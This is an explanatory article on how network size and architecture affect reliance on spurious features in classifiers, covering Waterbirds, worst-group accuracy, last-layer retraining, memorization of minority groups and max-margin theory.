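# How architecture and model size affect the core features networks learn under spurious correlation

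## Core features, spurious features and how they are measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without determining it. Classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort images or texts into categories, often rely on such patterns and then fail where the patterns no longer hold. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers have studied whether a network's size and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) affect how much it relies on spurious patterns and how well it learns the properties that matter. Their results differ, partly because they measured different things.

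*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example, an image dataset called Waterbirds. Each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on their usual background: there are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these 4,795 images correctly.

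In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, the property of the input that determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Which feature is core depends on the task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reversed the Waterbirds task by training a network to classify the background, which made the bird the spurious feature. The network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 77.4%, compared with 93.2% when they trained it on data without the correlation.

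### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, where the correlation fails. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest test accuracy over all groups, and worst-group error is 100% minus WGA.

Average accuracy hides the problem almost completely. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its WGA was 60.0%. Their test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, because the rare groups would otherwise have too few images to measure. They calculate the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* data. This gives in-distribution accuracy, the accuracy to expect on new data with the same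 group proportions as the training data. Waterbirds on land carry about 1.2% of the weight, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by little more than one percentage point.

### Training objectives and the size of a network

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ). Here n is the number of training examples, and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction for input xᵢ departs from its label yᵢ. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land barely affect the average.

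Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all groups contribute equally. On Waterbirds, this gives a waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land a weight of about 1.4. The method needs a group label for every training example. Class balancing equalizes the influence of the classes by removing, resampling or upweighting data, and needs only class labels. It leaves the spurious correlation in place. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, and randomly discarding landbirds until the classes are equal in size still leaves about 95% of each class on its usual background.

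A network is overparameterized when it is large enough to fit every training example, and the size at which this first happens is the interpolation threshold. The threshold depends on the data as well as the network, since a network that can fit five thousand images may be far too small to fit a million. Past the threshold, a network can get a training example right by memorizing it, which means fitting details peculiar to that example that do not help on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use "memorize" informally for networks that fit the minority examples perfectly in training but get many new ones wrong. The ResNet-50 above did this, classifying every training image correctly, including those in the smallest group, but reaching only 60.0% test accuracy in its worst group.

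### Last-layer retraining

Base WGA is the WGA of a network as trained, with its own last layer. It may be low because the network represents the bird poorly, or because it represents the bird well but gives it too little weight in the final decision. Kirichenko and colleagues devised a procedure, deep feature reweighting (DFR), that helps tell these causes apart.

It treats the network as two parts. The feature extractor, which is everything but the last layer, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50). The last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. DFR replaces only this last layer:

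1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, skewed training data. Then discard the last layer and freeze the extractor, so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Run held-out images, which the network has not trained on, through the extractor and save their embeddings. Rescale each number in the embedding to mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset: every example of the smallest group, and equally many at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so a full subset has 532 images.
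4. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier, that predicts the label from the embedding. Because 532 images cannot pin down 2,048 weights, add a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values (an ℓ1 penalty), which sets many of them to exactly zero. To choose its strength, fit on one half of the held-out data and check WGA on the other.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times with different random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.
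6. Put the averaged layer on the frozen extractor and test it on new images, group by group. The lowest accuracy is the DFR WGA.

On Waterbirds, DFR raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. A drop in average accuracy is expected when a classifier stops using a cue that predicts the correct label 95% of the time.

Base WGA also depends more on the details of training than DFR WGA does. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same architecture on Waterbirds under eight combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. Base WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while DFR WGA ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%. A difference in base WGA between two architectures can therefore result from the training settings, and a single base WGA figure is weak evidence about an architecture.

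Step 2 works better with held-out data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on training images, WGA on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% using held-out images. It rose to 89.0% when they kept the minority images out of the first stage and used them only for the retraining. Memorization probably explains the difference, because a network's embedding of an image it has already fitted is a poor guide to how it will embed new ones.

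*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) treats DFR WGA as a measure of core-feature quality, meaning how accurately the core feature can be decoded from the embedding. Because the extractor is frozen, the new layer can only use information already in the embedding. In the balanced subset, each background appears equally often with each label, so the background doesn't help predict the label, and a classifier that does well in all four groups has to rely on the bird.

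DFR is only a linear test, so it would give a low score to an embedding that contains the type of bird in a form no weighted sum can separate. Izmailov and colleagues also acknowledge that DFR may miss the best linear classifier for a given embedding, which could well happen with a few hundred examples and thousands of weights. A high DFR WGA is good evidence that the core feature is present and easy to read out, but a low one could mean either that the feature is missing or that it is hard to extract.

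### Three architectures

Most of the image experiments use networks from three families, which differ in how they combine information from distant parts of an image.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a stack of convolutional layers that slide small filters, mostly 3 by 3 positions, across the image. The network combines information from distant parts of the image only gradually, over many layers, and finally by averaging over all positions. Shortcut connections add each block's input to its output, which makes very deep stacks trainable. Larger ResNets are usually deeper, with sizes ranging from 18 to 152 layers, but an experimenter can also widen a ResNet by giving each layer more channels (parallel filters).

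*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a ResNet modernized step by step with design choices from transformers, but without attention. Its filters cover 7 by 7 positions in one channel at a time, and separate layers then mix the channels. The filters therefore cover a wider neighbourhood than those in a ResNet, but still a local one. The sizes (T, S, B, L and XL, from 29 to 350 million parameters) differ in the number of channels and blocks.

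The vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), splits an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and processes them with self-attention instead of sliding filters. Self-attention takes a weighted sum over all the patches, using weights the network computes from the patches themselves, so every patch can draw on every other from the first layer. The Base, Large and Huge versions have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters and differ in the number of layers and the length of the vector representing each patch.

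Researchers seldom train these networks on a small dataset like Waterbirds alone. They usually pretrain them first on a large general dataset, either ImageNet-1k (about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes) or its superset of some 14 million images, called both ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k. Then they fine-tune the networks, meaning that they continue training them on the target task. "Larger" can therefore mean two things. Researchers can enlarge a network, or a layer on top of fixed features, while keeping the training data the same (width at fixed data), or they can fine-tune a larger pretrained network (pretrained scale). How much the extra size helps depends on the amount of pretraining data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the Large vision transformer did worse than the Base version after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, about equally well with 14 million images, and clearly better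 only with 303 million.

### The benchmarks

Six datasets recur. Sagawa and colleagues set up Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in their present form in 2019. CivilComments and FMOW are part of *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. The group sizes below come from Izmailov and colleagues, except those for UrbanCars, which follow from the construction that *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes.

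| Benchmark | Task | Spurious attribute | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background, water or land | 56 waterbirds on land (1%) |
| CelebA hair colour | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 blond men (1%) |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words in the second sentence | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (1%) |
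| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a gender, religion or other listed identity | 12,731 toxic comments that mention none (5%) |
| FMOW | Building or land use in a satellite image, 62 classes | World region | 1,582 images from Africa (2%) |
| UrbanCars | Urban or country car | Background, and a second object in the scene | About 10 images per class in which both mislead (0.25%) |

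The correlations differ considerably in strength. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs have a negation word. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so the attribute is a weak cue even in training. In CelebA, about 98% of the men and 76% of the women are not blond, so the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond". Blond people make up only 15% of the dataset, so errors on blond men may come from the rarity of the class as well as from gender.

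FMOW fits the definitions least well. Its groups are defined by region alone, not by region and label together, and the aim is good accuracy in every region rather than a classifier that ignores region. The data also shift in time. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, according to *Suitability Filter* (2025), while the validation and test images that Izmailov and colleagues used date from 2016 and 2017. Because DFR refits the last layer on the later images, part of any gain on FMOW may come from adapting to newer images.

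Worst-group accuracies on CivilComments should not be compared when they are based on different groupings. Kirichenko and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a label with one of eight identities, and measured a DFR worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. Izmailov and colleagues merged the identities into a single attribute, which leaves four groups, and measured 78.8% with the same kind of language model.

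UrbanCars has two spurious attributes, the background and an object, each of which matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the other. A ResNet-50 trained by ERM in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reached 98.5% in-distribution accuracy. Accuracy was 8 points lower on images where only the background didn't match the label, 10 points lower where only the object didn't, and 61 points lower where neither did. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. A test that varies one attribute at a time would have missed most of this failure.

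Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that, when training uses reweighting, enlarging a network past the interpolation threshold makes it perform worse on minority groups. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks tend to represent the core features better.

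## The case that larger networks rely more on spurious features

The main evidence for this position comes from the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. In their 2019 work, giving extra weight to the worst-performing groups had helped only when strong regularization, a penalty on large network weights, stopped the networks from fitting every training example. Adding parameters makes it easier to fit every example, so they suspected it might do similar harm. To test this, they widened the models without adding training data and trained them with reweighting.

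### The CelebA and Waterbirds experiments

On the CelebA hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues trained ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96, using weak regularization and no data augmentation. Worst-group error was unstable between epochs, so they averaged it over the last 10 of 50 epochs.

The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. As width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose to over 60%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. The worst group for the large networks was blond men.

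The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler model, built in three steps:

1. Pass each image through a frozen ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to get its embedding x.
2. Multiply x by a random matrix W with m rows and set negative results to zero. This gives m random features, written ReLU(Wx).
3. Fit a logistic regression to the m random features, with reweighting and practically no regularization.

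The models ranged in size from 1 to 10,000 random features. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, at 90 features, where worst-group training error was 17.7%. Among models large enough to reach zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

Training adjusts only the logistic regression weights in this model. The ResNet-18 is frozen and W is random, so the model doesn't learn image features. Every model size starts from the same embeddings, and a larger m preserves more of their information, so the larger models had at least as much information about the bird as the smaller ones. They still did worse on the minority groups. The experiment is good evidence about how a classifier uses the features it receives, but not about whether larger networks learn better or worse features. The CelebA networks did learn their own features, but Sagawa and colleagues measured only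 their base accuracy, which does not separate poor features from a poor last layer.

### Size under ordinary training

The rising error curves all come from reweighted training. In an appendix, Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments with ERM and found high worst-group error at every size. Average error still fell with size, to a low of 4.6% on CelebA at width 96 and 4.2% on Waterbirds at 6,000 random features. The table gives worst-group test errors, including for the synthetic dataset described below.

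| Dataset | Reweighting, best small model | Reweighting, models with zero training error | ERM, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% at the largest widths | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | About 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% | Over 48% |

The large reweighted models did about as badly on their worst group as models trained without reweighting. So in these experiments, extra size cancelled the benefit of reweighting but did not make ordinary training noticeably worse. Intuitively, once a model fits a minority image with almost no loss, even a heavily weighted loss is close to zero and has little influence on what the model learns.

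This limits what the result implies for networks in general use, because most are trained without group labels and so without reweighting. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, noted that researchers understand the effect of overparameterization under ERM less well, and they analysed it mathematically. To measure spurious reliance, they replace the main object in an image, such as a boat on blue water, with an object from an unrelated image, then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. If the model ignores the background, this covariance is zero.

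For linear regression with more examples than input dimensions and no regularization, Bombari and Mondelli proved that this covariance is zero on average. An overparameterized two-layer network behaved differently. They trained it on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and it relied on the spurious feature even with almost no regularization. To explain the difference, they studied a random-features model like the one above, but for regression. When it has far more random features than training examples, its predictions match those of a linear regression with the penalty

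λ̃ = 2μ̃²d / (μ₁²n) + 2dλ / (μ₁²p).

Here n is the number of examples, 2d the number of input dimensions, p the number of random features and λ the penalty the experimenter sets. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ describe the linear and non-linear parts of the function applied to each random feature. The first term is positive even when λ is zero. In linear regression, a moderate penalty of this kind makes the model rely on the spurious feature.

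The model's size p appears only in the second term, which disappears when λ is zero. Without explicit regularization, adding features to an already very large model should therefore not change how much it relies on the spurious feature. This fits the poor worst-group error that Sagawa and colleagues found at every size under ERM. It helps explain why a large model can keep a spurious correlation, but it gives no reason to expect the largest models to be the worst.

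### When extra size hurts

In real datasets, groups can differ in ways other than the spurious attribute, such as how many of their images are mislabelled. To remove such differences, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 training points with 200 dimensions each. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each 1 or −1, and they agree for 90% of the points. The first 100 dimensions are core features, each equal to the label y plus noise with a variance of 100. The other 100 are spurious features, each equal to the attribute a plus noise with a variance of 1.

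With these settings, the spurious attribute predicts the training labels better than the core features do. Averaging the 100 core features reduces the variance of the noise to 1, so even an ideal classifier that uses only those features is right about 84% of the time. Averaging the spurious features recovers the spurious attribute almost perfectly, and that attribute matches the label 90% of the time.

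Sagawa and colleagues fitted the same kind of random-features model as on Waterbirds, again with reweighting. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. The large models did very well on the majority groups and poorly on the minority groups. Because the groups differ only in whether a agrees with y, this suggests that the large models relied on the spurious features. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the spurious features with noise centred on zero. Increasing model size then no longer raised worst-group error, and a large model had the lowest.

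They also varied two properties of the data:

- **The majority fraction**, meaning the share of points where a agrees with y. Raising it increased worst-group error at all sizes and made extra size more harmful. At 50%, where a carries no information about the label, large models had lower worst-group error than every small model.
- **The relative informativeness of the spurious features**, measured as the noise variance of the core features divided by that of the spurious features. This ratio is 100 in the main experiment. Sagawa and colleagues changed it by changing only the spurious noise, which barely affected the small models. The higher the ratio, the more extra size hurt. Small models beat large ones only when the ratio was at least 1.

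Extra size therefore helps rather than hurts when the groups are balanced enough or the spurious features are noisy enough. Average error fell with size in every setting, so average accuracy would not show whether extra size helps or hurts on a given dataset.

It is less clear how the second property carries over to images. In the synthetic data, the core features are noisy, so no model could classify perfectly from them alone. In Waterbirds, the bird's species fully determines the label, so a model could in principle classify perfectly from the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that models might instead favor a spurious feature because the core feature is more complex to compute, and left that case to future work.

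Regularization also changes the effect of size. With a much stronger penalty (0.1 on CelebA, compared with 0.0001 in the main experiment), large reweighted models no longer fitted every training example. Their worst-group error fell, although their average error rose. A small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the synthetic data, but extra size now seemed to help on Waterbirds. With a penalty of 10, large models outperformed small ones on Waterbirds and the synthetic data. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this wider range of penalties on CelebA because each one would have required retuning the learning rate.

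### Discarding data reverses the effect

If larger networks do worse because the groups are imbalanced, balancing the groups should remove the harm. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling. They drew a group-balanced subset of the training data, much as DFR does with held-out data, and trained the model on it with ERM. The subset contained 3.4% of the training data for CelebA and 4.6% for Waterbirds.

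On these subsets, increasing the size of the model lowered both average and worst-group error. The comparison on CelebA is striking:

| CelebA model | Training data | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with reweighting | All | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, with subsampling | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

However, subsampling raises average error. The widest network trained by ERM on all the data had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of the large subsampled network. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since gender helps predict hair colour on test data with the usual proportions. But the subsampled network also had far fewer images to learn from, and Sagawa and colleagues saw a tension between using large models and using all the data.

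The reversal is also the best evidence that size alone does not explain their result. Reweighting and subsampling both give every group equal influence on the training loss, yet extra size increased worst-group error with reweighting and reduced it with subsampling. A large network can learn to recognize blond hair on men from about 5,500 images, but it failed to do so from the full, imbalanced dataset, when it could fit the 1,387 blond men in some other way.

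### Minority groups fitted in training but failed at test

More recent studies have looked for memorization of minority groups in networks trained by ERM. The argument about size depends on this memorization, but the studies did not vary network size systematically, so they provide evidence about memorization but not about the effect of size.

The clearest examples come from Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained ResNet-18s from random initial weights on nine small datasets. Eight of these are pairs of artificially skewed versions of four tasks, with 800 training images each:

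- **Squares:** judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the spurious attribute.
- **Smiling:** detect a smile in a CelebA photograph, with the opacity of an added watermark as the spurious attribute.
- **Blond:** detect blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute.
- **Camelyon17:** detect cancer in a tissue image, with the hospital it came from as the spurious attribute.

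In the symmetric versions, the spurious attribute matches the label for 98% of each class. In the asymmetric versions, one class is skewed this way and the other is evenly split. Each minority group has 8 training images. In the ninth dataset, Follicles, the maturity of ovarian follicles naturally correlates with their size, and the smallest group has 93 training images.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the training images and on new images. It also shows test accuracy after three attempts to correct the network: DFR; Group DRO, which retrains all layers with more weight on the groups with the highest loss; and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

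| Dataset | Training WGA | Test WGA | After DFR | After Group DRO | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 12.5% | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 100.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 100.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
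| Blond, asymmetric | 100.0% | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100.0% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100.0% | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 49.4% | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In seven of the nine datasets, the network classified every training image correctly, but its worst-group accuracy at test was between 1.0% and 42.1%. In the other two, the network failed without memorizing the training images. On Follicles, for example, it misclassified about half of its worst group in both training and testing.

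For several datasets, the CFKD results show that these networks had learned the core feature despite their low DFR figures. CFKD alters images until the network's prediction changes. A second network, trained on balanced data, then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. In this study, Delzer and Bender then retrained only the last layer. On the asymmetric Smiling data, this raised WGA from 1.0% to 84.4%, so the frozen layers must already have represented smiles well. DFR reached only 1.5% with the same frozen layers, probably because it had just 32 images to learn from, all of which the network had already fitted.

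The comparison between methods is also rough, because the validation sets for the eight skewed datasets contained only two images per minority group. Delzer and Bender warned that this made the choice of settings and stopping points unreliable.

With more data and a pretrained network, the fit to the minority groups can be much less complete. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and measured its accuracy in each group:

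| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Accuracy was about 12 points lower on the test set than on the training set in both minority groups, and less than 2 points lower in the majority groups, which is consistent with some memorization. But the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water even in the training set, so memorization can explain only a small part of its errors.

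You and colleagues also traced part of the fit to a few channels. Disabling up to three of them changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points in a minority group, but by at most about 2 points in the majority groups. Accuracy on new minority images stayed fairly stable, which suggests that these channels mainly helped with the specific training images.

Another measure of memorization is how much a network's prediction for a training image depends on having trained on that image. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) estimated this dependence for Waterbirds and found that it was greater for minority images, such as waterbirds on land, than for majority images.

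These measurements show that memorization accompanies poor minority accuracy, but not that memorization causes it. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, tested for a causal link by modifying a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. They added a layer that passes on the same 20% of its input neurons for every image, plus a random selection of the other 80% specific to each training image. This encourages the network to store details of individual images in the other 80%, which can then be switched off. With all neurons active, test WGA levelled off at about 45%, much as it did under ERM. With the other 80% switched off, the same network reached about 80% WGA.

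## Why a network that can memorize may prefer the spurious feature

A network that can fit every training example can do so in many ways. It could learn the core feature and memorize the examples it doesn't predict correctly, or learn the spurious feature and memorize the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) proposed that training tends to find the solution that requires less memorization, and they proved a version of this for a linear model.

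### A linear model with room to memorize

In a neural network, it is hard to tell which weights store a particular example. The linear model avoids this problem by having separate inputs for memorization. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each 1 or −1, and every example has three parts:

- **One core feature**, equal to y plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with variance σ²_core.
- **One spurious feature**, equal to a plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²_spu.
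- **N noise features**, which are random numbers with mean zero and variance σ²_noise/N, unrelated to y or a.

The classifier gives each feature a weight and uses the sign of the weighted sum as its prediction. The number of noise features, N, sets the size of the model. At N = 0 the model has two weights and cannot fit all n training examples, but it can when N is much larger than n.

With many noise features, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes that example's score but barely changes the score of any other example, including new ones. The noise weights are a sum Σ αᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the noise vector of training example i and αᵢ is a number. By definition, the model memorizes example i when |αᵢ| is at least γ²/σ²_noise, for some constant γ.

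In a simulation, large versions of this model had about the same worst-group error as large random-features models. Very small versions did better than very small random-features models, because the linear model receives the core feature directly, while a few random features cannot represent it well.

### Why reweighting stops mattering

An example's margin is its label times its score, y(w·x), where w is the list of weights. The margin is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the weights increases every margin and lowers the loss. Without regularization, the weights therefore keep growing while their direction converges.

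For a large margin, the logistic loss is roughly exp(−margin), so multiplying an example's loss by c has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln c. On Waterbirds, reweighting gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to a margin difference of about 4.1. This difference matters when margins are close to 1 but is negligible when they are in the thousands. In the limit, the direction of the network's weights depends only on the examples with the smallest margins. ERM and reweighting both converge in direction to the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length.

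The same classifier has a second description. Instead of fixing the length of w and maximizing the smallest margin, one can require every margin to be at least 1 and make w as short as possible:

minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The minimum-norm separator is the shortest w that meets these constraints. It points in the same direction as the max-margin classifier, so it makes the same predictions. Group weights do not appear in the constraints, so changing them does not affect the solution. Subsampling can work where reweighting fails because discarding majority examples removes constraints, which can change the solution.

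Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended this equivalence to methods that change the example weights during training, such as Group DRO. In linear regression, each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the model's weights, whatever importance the method gives each example. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly. They trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits using ERM, reweighting and Group DRO, and all three converged to the same model weights. They proved a similar result for extremely wide neural networks, which behave like linear models on fixed features, so the proof doesn't cover networks whose features change substantially during training.

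### The norm of each solution

Because the noise vectors are almost perpendicular, each memorized example separately adds αᵢ²σ²_noise to the squared norm. Sagawa and colleagues used this to compare separators that ignore the core feature with separators that ignore the spurious one.

Suppose the spurious feature has almost no noise and a weight of 1. Every majority example then has a margin of about 1 and needs no memorization. A minority example has a margin of about −1, so the noise weights have to raise it by 2, which adds 4/σ²_noise to the squared norm. Proposition 1 states that, when N is large enough, there is with high probability a separator that ignores the core feature and has

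‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂n_min/σ²_noise,

where n_min is the number of minority examples and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Its norm does not depend on the number of majority examples.

A separator that uses only the core feature treats all groups alike. But if that feature is noisy, it points the wrong way for a fixed fraction of examples in every group, and the model has to memorize them. According to Proposition 2, every separator that ignores the spurious feature has, with high probability,

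‖w‖² ≥ γ₃n/σ²_noise

for some constant γ₃. This bound grows with the total number of examples. When the minority is a small enough part of the data, the spurious feature therefore gives the shorter separator.

### Theorem 1 and its conditions

The full theorem also covers separators that use both features. It requires:

- a majority fraction of at least 1 − 1/2001, or about 99.95%;
- at least 100 minority examples;
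- σ²_core of at least 1;
- σ²_spu of at most 1/(16 ln(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- σ²_noise of at most n_maj/600².

Under these conditions, once N is large enough, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. By contrast, a reweighted model with no noise features has a worst-group error below 1/4. The second result assumes a majority fraction of 1 − 1/2001, σ²_core = 1, σ²_spu = 0 and unlimited examples in both the majority and the minority.

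The theorem's conditions are extreme. The first two imply at least 200,000 majority examples, and with that many, the variance of the spurious noise can be at most about 0.004. In Waterbirds, minority examples make up 5% of the training set, about 100 times the share that the theorem allows. The theorem proves that extra size can cause this failure, but it does not show that the same mechanism explains the results on Waterbirds or CelebA. The evidence that the mechanism applies at milder imbalances comes from the simulations, which used a majority fraction of 90%.

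The lower bound of 2/3 applies to both ERM and reweighting, since they converge to the same classifier, but the upper bound of 1/4 applies only to reweighting. So the theorem, like the experiments, shows harm from extra size only when the small model is trained with reweighting.

### A worked count

Counting the examples that each classifier must memorize illustrates why a network may prefer the spurious feature, though this count is not the theorem itself. Suppose the spurious feature has no noise. A classifier that uses only this feature has to memorize every minority example. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorize every example in which noise reverses that feature's sign. This happens in 15.9% of examples when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and in about 2.3% when the standard deviation is 0.5.

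| Training data | Core noise (standard deviation) | Memorized when using the spurious feature | Memorized when using the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, 300 minority | 1 | **300** | 476 |
| 3,000 examples, 600 minority | 1 | 600 | **476** |
| Balanced subset of 600, 300 minority | 1 | 300 | **95** |
| 3,000 examples, 300 minority | 0.5 | 300 | **68** |

The first row has the same size, majority fraction and core noise (after averaging) as the synthetic dataset in which large reweighted models failed. The spurious feature requires less memorization here, but it would not if minority examples made up more than 15.9% of the data.

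Subsampling helps by reducing the number of examples a classifier must memorize if it uses the core feature. Discarding 2,400 majority examples to balance the groups cuts that number from 476 to 95, while a classifier that uses the spurious feature must still memorize 300 minority examples. Reweighting keeps all 3,000 examples, so a model that fits them all must still memorize more with the core feature (476) than with the spurious one (300).

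The count makes two simplifying assumptions: that every memorized example has equal weight and that the classifier uses only one feature. The second can lead to the wrong answer. If the spurious feature were as noisy as the core feature, the classifier would have to memorize about 681 examples to use it alone, compared with 476 for the core feature, so the count would favor the core feature. Yet Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size began to hurt at about this noise level. The minimum-norm separator can combine the two features, and it may give the spurious one enough weight to fail on the minority.

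### If the core feature is perfectly reliable

Proposition 2 depends on noise in the core feature, so it does not apply when the core feature fully determines the label, as in Waterbirds.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with one core and one spurious feature, each equal to 1 or −1. The core feature always equals the label. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, however rare the minority examples are, because a core weight of 1 already gives every example a margin of 1.

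When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to random features of handwritten digits, the norm of the weights grew with the number of training images. They suspected this was because larger datasets contain more rare and difficult examples. Fitting only the minority examples with the core features therefore takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset with them. A classifier can reduce its norm by using the spurious feature for the majority and smaller core weights for the minority.

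Let ρ be the smallest norm that fits the minority using only core features, divided by the smallest norm that fits all the data this way. If the spurious feature is 1 or −1, its weight w_sp in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

The lower bound guarantees a positive spurious weight only when ρ is below 0.25. At ρ = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, and at ρ = 1 it cannot be positive. This version of the argument suits Waterbirds better because it requires birds that are hard to recognize rather than birds whose appearance contradicts their label.

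The scale of a feature also matters. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear model on a perfect core feature, 298 noise features and a spurious feature that was ten times as large as the core feature and matched the label in 90% of cases. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy on new examples was about 90% where the spurious feature matched the label and about 30% where it didn't. A larger feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score, and the noise features let the model fit the training examples where the spurious feature didn't match the label.

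This model had only 300 weights for its 1,000 examples, but it was overparameterized in the sense that it could fit every example, because the core feature alone separates the classes. Puli and colleagues proved that the failure can occur with fewer weights than examples, so parameter count alone is not enough to tell whether a model is at risk. They also proved that, in this setting, a linear classifier with the same margin on every example must rely only on the core feature. Losses that encourage equal margins reduced reliance on spurious features in several image and text tasks.

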